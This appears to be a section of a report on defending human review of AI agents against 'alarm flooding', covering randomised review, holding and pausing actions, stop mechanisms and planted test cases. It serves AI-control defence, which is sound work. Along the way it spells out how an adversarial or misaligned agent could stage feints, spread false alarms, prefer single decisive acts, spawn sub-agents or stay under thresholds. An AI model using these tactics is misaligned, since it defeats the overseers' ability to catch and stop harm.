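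The researchers tested FALCON on four collections of images, using simulated experts whose accuracy rose briefly and then fell. On one collection, the experts' accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and then declined towards 40% to 50%. The AI model alone was right 65% of the time, so the experts were more accurate than the model at their peak but less accurate once exhausted. FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods that assume people never tire, whatever share of the images went to people.

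*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a method that deals with limited capacity instead of fatigue. One model estimates the chance that an alert is real, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A program then assigns the alerts to minimize expected cost without giving any analyst more than they can handle. A company can change the workload limits without retraining the models, which suits a team that works in shifts.

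Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on alerts about fraudulent bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4% across six scenarios, but did no better than random assignment in one of them. The gain is useful but modest, because better assignment does not give analysts more time to review alerts.

Neither test included an adversary, and both systems appear to have the same weakness against one. When people are tired or out of time, the AI model judges the remaining cases. This makes sense when the overload is accidental, because an exhausted person might do worse. But an adversary could stage difficult feints until the system began sending hard cases to the model, then commit a harmful act that the model is bad at recognising.

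### Random review and game theory

Schlenker and colleagues make alert assignments harder to exploit by choosing them partly at random, with probabilities that reflect each analyst's speed and skill. An attacker who knows the probabilities still can't tell who will examine a given alert, or whether anyone will. The model uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

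Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, believed they were the first to study triage against attackers who adapt to it. Their model works as follows:

1. The defender divides alerts into classes and gives each possible order of the classes a probability.
2. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not which order will come up, and chooses the attack with the highest expected gain.
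3. The defender draws an order and works through the classes until time runs out. Within a class, the defender can review alerts in random order so that the attacker gains nothing from careful timing.

A fixed order tells the attacker which classes the defender is unlikely to reach. Suppose reviewers can clear 250 alerts a day and receive 250 high-ranked and 500 low-ranked ones. A harmful act that escapes review does $200,000 of damage if its alert is high-ranked and $100,000 if it is low-ranked. An attacker who knows the policy will choose whichever kind of act has the higher expected damage:

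| Policy | High-ranked alerts reviewed | Low-ranked alerts reviewed | Expected damage from the attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked alerts first | 100% | 0% | $100,000 |
| Same chance for every alert | 33% | 33% | $133,000 |
| Best random mix | 60% | 20% | $80,000 |

The best mix makes the two kinds of act equally attractive, since 40% of $200,000 and 80% of $100,000 are both $80,000. Random review that gives every alert the same chance is worse than the fixed order in this example, because it leaves the most damaging acts with too little scrutiny.

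A 20% chance of review is a strong defence against an adversary who has to act repeatedly. Over ten separate harmful acts, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that people review at least one. On average they would review only two of the ten, so much depends on what happens after the first discovery. A misaligned model would lose far more from being discovered than an outsider with a disposable account.

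The same policy gives a single decisive act only a 20% chance of being reviewed. An adversary who understands this will prefer one large act to ten small ones. A company should therefore have people check every action that could do irreversible damage by itself, or prevent agents from taking such actions, rather than rely on random review.

Random review also works better when one attack sets off many alerts. In Tong and colleagues' data, the 1,230 alerts from the brute-force attack would be mixed with about 7,200 false ones of the same kind in a half-hour period. Ten random reviews would have a 79% chance of including at least one real alert. An attack on a website set off only 6 alerts, among about 1,600 false ones. Ten random reviews would have about a 4% chance of including at least one of those 6.

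Tong and colleagues gave their simulated attacker even more information, including which alerts the defender had not yet investigated. They trained one program to choose which alerts to investigate and another to choose attacks. Each repeatedly learned the best reply to the other's current mix of policies and added that reply to its own mix. In the intrusion test, the resulting defense policy cut losses by about half compared with dividing reviews evenly among the kinds of alert. Dividing reviews evenly did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities. In a second test, on credit card fraud, a simpler method sometimes did better than the learned policy against an attacker who always went for the most valuable targets.

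Yan and colleagues added a cap on the time investigators could spend on each class of alert. Their policy deterred every simulated employee from misusing records, even when investigators had time for only about a fifth of the hospital's alerts. That result depends on the penalty for getting caught, which the researchers chose. A misaligned model or an anonymous attacker might be much harder to deter.

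None of these three models includes alarm flooding. Laszka and colleagues assume false alerts arise independently of the attack, and Tong and colleagues assume they come only from ordinary users. Yan and colleagues put the chance that attackers could manipulate the number of alerts at "almost zero", because the attackers would lose more than they could gain. That is plausible for an employee who wants to read a neighbour's medical record, but less so for an AI agent that can trigger false alarms for free.

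A flood greatly weakens a policy designed for ordinary days. In the example, 400 high-ranked feints would lower the chance of review for high-ranked alerts from 60% to 23%, and the attacker could then expect to do $154,000 of damage. Recalculating the mix for the new numbers would move every review to the high-ranked class and reduce the expected damage to $123,000. Yan and colleagues' cap would stop a flood in one class from taking time from the others, but it could not protect the flooded class.

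If the 400 feints were low-ranked instead, a low-ranked alert's chance of being reviewed would fall from 20% to 11%, and the chance of reviewing at least one of ten harmful acts would fall from 89% to 69%. Random review therefore gets gradually worse as feints increase, whereas ranking by score can fail completely once enough feints outrank the harmful act.

### What a source's record shows

A triage system can also rank alerts by the account that caused them. If nearly all of an account's past alerts were false, its next one could go at the bottom of the list. This is reasonable if the monitor has been wrongly flagging the account's normal work, but if the account is flooding the monitor on purpose, lowering its priority is what the adversary wants.

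Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability from new evidence, shows how a record of false alerts can either raise or lower the probability that an account's next alert is real. Suppose 1 in 100 accounts is flooding the monitor. A flooding account has a 90% chance of causing ten false alerts in a week, and an ordinary one has a 2% chance. Suppose also that 1 in 20 alerts from a flooding account is real, compared with 1 in 1,000 from an ordinary one.

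Out of 10,000 accounts, 90 of the 100 flooding ones and 198 of the 9,900 ordinary ones would cause ten false alerts in a week. An account that does so therefore has a 31% chance of being a flooding one (90 ÷ 288). It is still more likely to be innocent, but the chance that its next alert is real has risen from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 61. In the earlier cost-loss example, a review was worthwhile if that chance was above 1 in 400, so the ten false alerts have made the account's next alert worth reviewing.

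The result depends heavily on how common flooding is. If only 1 in 100,000 accounts were flooding the monitor, the chance that the next alert was real would stay at about 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows the true rate of flooding, so a company can't confidently calculate the right priority for such an account.

The company can instead investigate the pattern as one event, with a reviewer opening a single case to find out why the account caused ten false alerts in a week. If a badly written detection rule caused them, the company can correct it. If the account had no good reason for what it did, the false alerts become evidence against it, and reviewers can go back through the rest of its activity. Meanwhile, its new alerts should keep their normal priority, even if the company slows or pauses the account.

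An adversary could spread deliberate false alarms over many accounts so that no account had an unusual record. Investigators should therefore include similar alerts from different accounts, and when the alerts come from AI agents, they should treat all copies of a model as one source.

A clean record calls for similar caution. An account that has triggered no alerts for a year is probably harmless, but a patient adversary would try to build the same record before acting. The company can reasonably review such an account less often, as long as it never exempts the account from random review.

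## Keeping oversight working during a flood

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if agents keep acting while alerts wait for review. A weather service can't delay a tornado until a forecaster has reviewed the alert, but a company can block an agent's flagged action until a person approves it. A shortage of reviewers then delays the action instead of letting it through.

Holding flagged actions until a reviewer approves them answers only part of the argument. A reviewer who is rushed or no longer trusts the monitor can still approve a harmful action, and holding does nothing to stop harmful actions that the monitor never flags. It also requires the monitor to judge an action before the agent takes it, whereas OpenAI's March arrangement for coding agents began the review only after a session had ended.

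### Proceed, hold or slow down

When alerts exceed review capacity, a company can let the flagged actions proceed and review them later, if at all. It can hold each flagged action until someone reviews it. Or it can reduce the agents' activity so that fewer new alerts arrive while reviewers catch up.

The ten reviewers in the earlier example can clear 160 half-hour alerts a day and normally receive 120. If an adversary adds 200 alerts in one day, the reviewers get through half of the 320. If the company lets flagged actions proceed, it then has a 50% chance of missing a given harmful act that day. Holding flagged actions until they are reviewed removes this risk, but it also delays about 60 of the 120 ordinary actions, nearly all of which are legitimate work.

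The disruption gets worse if the flood continues. The reviewers have only 40 reviews a day to spare, so a steady rate of more than 40 feints a day makes the queue of held actions grow without limit. An adversary who can't hide a harmful act can therefore stop useful work instead, which may be all that a saboteur or an extortionist wants. Stopping work could also be a first step toward getting the harmful act through, because managers who have lost a week's work to false alarms will be tempted to switch the hold off.

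Holding every flagged action for review interrupts harmless work even when nobody is attacking. In the 100,000-action example, each task has 100 actions and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. If these false alarms are independent of each other, 63% of harmless tasks would stop for review at least once. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 10% would.

Slowing the agents is a compromise. After the one-day flood, the ten reviewers have a backlog of 160 alerts. If the flood has ended and ordinary alerts fall in proportion to the agents' activity, the company's options are:

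| Agents' activity | Time to clear the backlog | Agent work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 days | None |
| Half | 1.6 days | 0.8 of a day |
| Paused | 1 day | 1 day |

If an ongoing flood comes from a single agent, slowing only that agent avoids needlessly slowing the rest. Suppose one agent causes all 200 extra alerts each day. Cutting its activity to a tenth should reduce the extra alerts to about 20 a day, which the reviewers can handle.

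### Reversible actions and single sources

By the cost-loss rule, holding a flagged action in the 100,000-action example is worthwhile if the delay costs less than about $180, the average damage that holding the action prevents (1/112 of $20,000). For an action that could do $2 million of damage, the limit rises to about $18,000. If the company could undo the action for $500, even a $5 delay would cost too much.

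Whether the company can undo an action therefore matters more than how suspicious it looks. Combined with the number of sources, this suggests the following responses:

| | One source | Many sources |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | Let them proceed, keep a record, and slow or pause the source | Let them proceed, and slow all agents if the backlog keeps growing |
| Irreversible actions | Hold them and pause the source | Hold them everywhere, and slow other work to free reviewers |

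A company can often undo an action only for a limited time. If it keeps deleted files for 30 days, reviewers with the 91-day backlog from the earlier example would reach an alert about a deletion two months too late to restore the files. The company should therefore start holding such actions, or slow its agents, before the wait for a review gets close to the time limit for undoing them.

A short delay can make some irreversible actions reversible. For example, an agent can hold an email in an outbox for an hour instead of sending it at once. Reid and colleagues recommend cancellation windows of this kind, along with checkpoints that let a company roll back a long task after something goes wrong.

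Pausing a source must also stop everything it started. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may have launched other agents, which can keep running unnoticed after the first one stops. They recommend passing the shutdown order down to these sub-agents, limiting how long any of them can run, and capping how many can exist at once. Without such measures, a company could pause the agent it blamed for a flood and still receive alerts from that agent's sub-agents.

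### Limits on reviewers' load

In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, use "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster, and on a larger scale, than people can oversee. Reviewers may then trust automated outputs too readily, approve requests by reflex or stop engaging with the work. Over time they can also lose the skills they need to judge it. Reid and colleagues note that these problems can begin long before a failure gets through, so a company can't wait for an incident to find out whether its reviewers are overloaded.

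Their main remedy is to set a maximum sustainable load in advance for each reviewer, risk level and time period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers, rather than let the excess through unseen. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions at any time, but people should still review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have serious effects.

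Like Yan and colleagues' cap on each class of alert, a separate limit for each risk level protects the other levels when one is flooded, but it doesn't protect the flooded level. Pausing low-priority agents removes only the alerts those agents cause. If they cause 30 of the 120 ordinary alerts, pausing all of them makes room for only 30 deliberate false alarms.

The framework also calls for reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools, or reverse actions that have not fully taken effect. This authority is especially important during a flood, because a reviewer can end the flood by pausing the agent behind it instead of approving or rejecting 200 feints one by one.

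Reid and colleagues did not test these recommendations in an experiment, and they leave each company to find its own maximum load. A company could do this by gradually raising reviewers' workload and measuring when they start to miss known errors.

### An experiment with floods of approval requests

A limit on the number of requests can also apply to the agent. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, studied agents that must ask their user before they send money, delete files or email outsiders. They built a gateway, a program on a separate computer that every such request must pass through. It shows the user a card on their phone describing the actual action, because a compromised agent could describe it falsely.

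In the flooding attack, a compromised agent raises many requests until the user approves one. The gateway's standard limits are:

- Each session can have only one request waiting, and the gateway merges identical repeats.
- Each session can make at most six calls a minute.
- Each user can have at most three requests waiting across all sessions.
- After three refusals, the gateway locks the requester out.

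The approver was a computer model of a person. It checked the most noticeable parts of the card, such as the recipients and the amount, and missed each kind of discrepancy with a fixed probability. For example, it had a 20% chance of missing a change to the part of an email address before the @ sign, and a 5% chance of missing a plainly different website. Flooding always succeeded against this approver when there were no limits, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when there were.

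The limits help only partly because they reduce the number of chances that the agent gets but not the chance of a mistake each time. If an approver wrongly approves each harmful request with probability m, at least one of n requests succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, provided the mistakes are independent:

| Chance of a mistake per request | 1 request | 3 requests | 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
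| 20% | 20% | 49% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 33% |

An approver who makes a mistake 20% of the time will probably approve a harmful request eventually if the agent can keep asking. A lockout after three refusals cuts the agent's chance of success to about 50%, which is close to the experiment's results. A lockout after one refusal would cut it to 20%, but would also block any honest agent whose user has refused one request.

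The experiment does not directly test alarm flooding. The agent wins if the user approves any one of its harmful requests, so it can succeed by persisting, without tiring anyone or using up their time. A cap on waiting requests should help against alarm flooding too, since it prevents one agent from filling the queue.

The exact success rates deserve little weight. Each rests on about 20 trials, and Kodathala and colleagues give a range of 39% to 78% for the standard limits. They also chose the approver's error rates themselves, and they stress that no people took part.

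Their survey of existing software depends less on such assumptions. They examined ten popular toolkits for building agents and could test seven for flooding. None of the seven limited how many approval requests an agent could raise during a run. In five, a single turn by the model produced 20 waiting requests. Developers can add their own limits, but the default settings provide no protection against a flood.

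Reducing the chance of a mistake may help more than tightening the limit. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's own description, and 98% when they saw the gateway's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test's placeholder text looked suspicious. These tests used single requests instead of floods, but an approver with a 2% error rate would withstand persistent requests far better than one with a 20% rate.

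Letting users approve similar actions in advance can also reduce requests, but the results were mixed. With the gateway's "allow similar" option, one attack's success rate fell from 20% to zero against the approver that read the noticeable parts of the card. Against an approver that approved 30% of cards without reading them, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

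### How OpenAI stops a model

Holding and pausing are effective only if the company can stop a model. OpenAI described a system for this in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing. It halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism:

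1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. A job has to ask for permission each time it wants the model to produce more output. At the next request, the system sees that the job has been stopped and refuses.

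The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

The software that runs the model stops the job, so the job doesn't have to cooperate. Control Room also stops output if it fails or if someone tampers with it. A model or an attacker therefore can't free a job by disabling the system, but anyone who did disable it would halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research, which is the same drawback as holding, on a larger scale.

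Other companies are developing ways to stop an agent without relying on the agent itself. NVIDIA's agent platform, announced in September 2026, can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its restricted environment, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026).

Reviewers are still needed even when jobs can be stopped quickly, because the difficult part during a flood is deciding which jobs to stop. If OpenAI takes its full 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to try to disprove it, the final 35 seconds spent on stopping account for only about 1% of the delay.

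For some events, the company can make that decision in advance. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. No person has to review the alert first, so a flood of other alerts can't delay the stop. This alarm is also hard to set off with a harmless act, because a model that triggers it has usually done what the rule forbids.

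A stop can still be very disruptive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. That alarm was real, but if a false one could cause a pause of similar length, an adversary would need only one convincing false alarm to do great damage, and reviewers would be under heavy pressure to dismiss alerts.

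Smaller stops are therefore safer where they are enough. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a single session, the user decides whether to resume it. This spreads the reviews over thousands of users, so a flood in one session takes up only one person's time. But a user who wants the task finished may resume it too readily, and the user may be the attacker.

A company that holds agents' actions during a flood should also release them gradually afterwards and check that each still makes sense, since a purchase may have become a duplicate while it was on hold. Releasing hundreds of actions together could cause the same problem as an incident that OpenAI described on its public status page. A safety mechanism had paused some changes to the allocation of computing power, but automated systems kept adding changes to the queue based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended, all the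 changes took effect at once, and several models were disrupted for about 30 minutes.

### Reserve reviewers and a separate channel

The company can bring in more reviewers without losing any agent work, but it would need many of them to clear a large flood. To deal with all 320 alerts on the day of the flood, it would need ten more reviewers, which would double the team. Four more would clear 64 alerts a day. If they stayed for two days, the team would finish the backlog by the end of the second day, instead of four days after the flood.

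An adversary can respond to extra reviewers with more feints. Each extra reviewer can handle 16 half-hour feints a day, and if feints are easy to cause, the company will run out of people before the adversary runs out of feints. Reserve reviewers are most useful for keeping reviews on schedule during the hours it takes to find and stop the source of the flood.

Reserves also need practice, because nobody can learn to judge an agent's behaviour in the middle of a flood. Staff from other teams could spend a few hours a month reviewing ordinary alerts. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions to people even when automation could handle them, partly so that people keep their skills.

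A company can protect its most severe alerts by giving them dedicated reviewers and a separate channel to those reviewers. If two of the ten reviewers handle only severe alerts, a flood of ordinary ones can't delay their work. But the other eight can clear only 128 alerts a day, so spare capacity falls from 40 alerts a day to 8. The company can recover most of the lost capacity by having the two work on ordinary alerts until a severe one arrives.

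The separate channel also has to be hard to flood. If an alarming phrase in an agent's notes could trigger an alert there, feints would soon fill it. Evidence that data has left the company, or that an agent has used a password it should not have, is much harder to produce without doing harm. Since OpenAI's highest alert level has never fired for a real case, a channel for such alerts should be almost empty on a normal day, and even five alerts in an hour would be a reason to look for a common source.

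### Telling reviewers what happened

When an alert turns out to be false, reviewers should learn why, because the explanation can help them recognise the next deliberate false alarm. Explaining false alarms may also preserve trust, though the evidence for this among the public is thin.

Reviewers should also get feedback on alerts they dismissed, since otherwise they learn only about the mistakes that wasted time. A second person could re-examine a few dismissed alerts each week with no time limit and report the results to the first reviewer. The company would probably have to postpone this during a flood, but it should keep the records so reviewers can learn from them afterwards.

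### Planted test cases

A company can't count the harmful acts its reviewers miss, but it can plant test cases and count how many they catch. Reid and colleagues recommend adding synthetic failures, known-bad outputs and replays of past near misses to the reviewers' queue. The company already knows the right answer for cases it invents. For cases from its records, experts first decide the answer with as much time as they need. The company then compares that answer with what reviewers decide under a normal workload to see how much the workload affects their judgement.

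Even a few planted cases can reveal a large drop in the share that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers normally catch 90% of planted cases, and the company plants ten in a day. If they were still working at that rate, they would have about a 1 in 600 chance of catching five or fewer. Catching seven or fewer is less clear evidence of a drop, because it would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Reviewing ten half-hour cases also takes five hours, a quarter of the team's spare time, so planting many more would contribute to an overload.

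Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. In the running example, reviewers who can clear 250 of the 1,009 daily alerts see about two real ones a day. If ten of their 250 reviews were planted cases, nearly 5% would contain something to catch, instead of under 1%. Reviewers might look more carefully if they expected to find something, although Reid and colleagues' framework does not measure this.

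The test is misleading if reviewers can recognise the planted cases. It also measures only the kinds of failure that the company thought to plant. To learn whether a flood could hide a harmful act, the company should place some cases among similar false alerts, as an adversary would. Somebody outside the review team should keep a list of the planted cases, so that catching one does not shut down real work.

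Automated stages need tests too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring. A complete test would follow a planted case from the monitor to the person who can stop the agent, because a case could get lost between stages even if each stage works on its own.

### Early signs of a flood

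Reid and colleagues suggest tracking the age of the queue, the number of approvals per hour, the time spent on each case, the share of cases that reviewers escalate or overrule, and the catch rate on planted errors. Each measure can change for innocent reasons, so a company has to read them together:

| Measure | Possible sign of a flood | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 1,000 tasks | Rises, especially from a few sources | A new model or a badly written rule |
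| Age of the oldest alert | Rises | Staff are on holiday |
| Time per review | Falls as reviewers hurry, or rises because feints are hard to clear | New staff, or a different mix of cases |
| Approval rate | Rises | Agents are asking about more harmless actions |
| Catch rate on planted cases | Falls | The planted cases have become harder |

The approval rate is especially ambiguous. A rise from 95% to 99% could mean that reviewers have stopped reading, or that they correctly approved a large number of harmless feints. The second explanation is more likely if reviewers still catch the same share of planted cases, but if that share falls as approvals rise, they are probably skimming.

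A sudden flood is easy to see in the daily alert count. If the usual 120 alerts a day arrive independently and at a steady rate, the count will typically vary by about 11, so 40 extra alerts stand out. Ten extra a day would not stand out, but over 30 days they would add 300 to an expected 3,600, a total that typically varies by only about 60 by chance. A company should therefore check monthly totals as well as daily ones, and adjust both for growth in its use of agents.

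The company should also decide in advance how it will respond to each sign of overload, because overloaded reviewers will have trouble noticing that they are overloaded. For example, it could automatically slow low-priority agents when the oldest alert has waited four hours, and hold irreversible actions when reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted cases. An adversary who learned these rules could try to stay just short of triggering them. But if the company slows its agents before reviewers run out of time, an adversary who avoids the trigger never overloads the reviewers and has to discredit the monitor instead, which is slower.
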